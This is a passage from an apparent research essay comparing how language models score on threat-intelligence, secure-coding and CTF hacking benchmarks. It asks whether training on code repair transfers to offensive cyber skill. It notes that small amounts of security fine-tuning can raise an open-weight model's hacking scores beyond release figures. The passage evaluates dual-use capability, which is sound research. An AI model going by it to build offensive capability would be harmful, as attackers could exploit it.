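| Attributing attacks to known groups | 8.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 29.0 |
| Writing secure code, no hint | 61.2 | 43.1 | 29.4 | 52.5 |
| Repairing insecure code, no hint | 76.4 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 75.2 |

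Qwen3-Coder-Next came last on five of the six threat-intelligence tasks and first at writing and repairing secure code without a hint. Qwen had trained it on secure coding and on repairing vulnerabilities, and says it plans to add more threat-intelligence data. This suggests that security scores depend on what a developer trains for. But threat-intelligence questions also require remembering facts, and larger models generally remember more.

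Qwen3-Coder-Next was weak at recognising flaws, as it was in TOSSS. Given pairs of similar functions, one vulnerable and one safe, it judged both correctly in only 0.88% of pairs, compared with 20.55% for GLM-4.7. Qwen treats the low figure as the best result, but the measure counts correct pairs, so higher is better. All five models scored close to 50% on individual functions, no better than guessing.

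The report has no CTF or exploitation test, so it can't show whether Qwen3-Coder-Next's coding skill helps the model attack anything. It leaves those tests to future models.

### Security training and the reverse test

The opposite experiment would train a model on security and check whether its coding improves. The main results for Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo cover only CTF benchmarks. SWE-bench scores for their models before and after tuning would supply the missing half of τ. For SWE-agent-LM, those scores would also show whether learning to hack reduces a model's coding skill.

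Small models built for defenders don't fill the gap either. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) tuned four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters at IBM. The models' average scores on nine security benchmarks rose by 7 to 14 points over the standard versions. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 65.9% to 80.4%, passing gpt-oss-120b, a general model fifteen times its size, which scored 74.2%.

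Those benchmarks test knowledge and threat analysis, and CAIBench found that such knowledge doesn't imply skill at attacking. Levi and colleagues chose not to train offensive skills. They also evaluated secure code generation, which is closer to coding but doesn't measure repository repair. But their result does show that training a small model for a field can let it overtake a much larger one in that field.

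### Does transfer need scale?

These models are small, and skill may transfer only in much larger ones. Software tuning reduced the number of puzzles solved to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model and by a little under half for the 32-billion-parameter model. If the damage keeps shrinking with size, it could turn into a gain in much larger models. Developers of large models also mix coding data with a lot of other material, which protects against overfitting.

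Qwen3-Coder-Next is evidence that training in one subject can improve performance in another. It scored 83.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% for its base model, Qwen3-Next, while the two models' general knowledge scores were nearly the same. Qwen attributes the gain to code reasoning, but the training data also included mathematical web pages. OpenAI's first Codex models also did better on the company's cyber ranges than the general models they were based on.

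However, two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend, and larger coding models haven't always been better at hacking. GPT-5.2-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's CTF puzzles. Qwen3-Coder solved 24.5% of the 323 puzzles, while DeepSeek-V3, a general model, solved 30.3%. But direct security training raised CTF scores at every model size Zhuo and colleagues tried. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly on finding vulnerabilities, which suggests it didn't expect coding training to be enough.

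The evidence that the two skills can be trained separately is stronger at the model sizes researchers have tested, which are much smaller than the leading models. The tuned Qwen3 32B solved 7 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a benchmark that the best models of 2026 have saturated. Small models' failures are also hard to interpret, because a refusal, a badly formatted command and a lack of skill all score zero. Counting only the runs in which a model issued valid commands and kept working would help, as long as researchers report how many runs they excluded.

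For open-weight models, the amount of security training needed matters as much as the amount of transfer. If 486 sessions can raise a model's CTF score by 6 to 10 points, the score at release understates what someone else could get from the same model. Meta did not test CWM after such retraining because it assumed an attacker wouldn't be an expert in developing language models.

A decisive experiment would take models of several sizes from one family, tune separate copies of each on equal numbers of bug-repair sessions, CTF sessions or unrelated computer tasks in the same format, and then test every copy on both bug repair and CTF puzzles. If skill transfers only in larger models, bug-repair training should beat the unrelated training on CTF puzzles in those models but not in the smaller ones. If developers must train each skill separately, bug-repair training should have no such advantage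 at any size. Reliably distinguishing a 23% solve rate from 28% takes about 1,200 attempts per model, or roughly four at each of Cyber-Zero's 323 puzzles.
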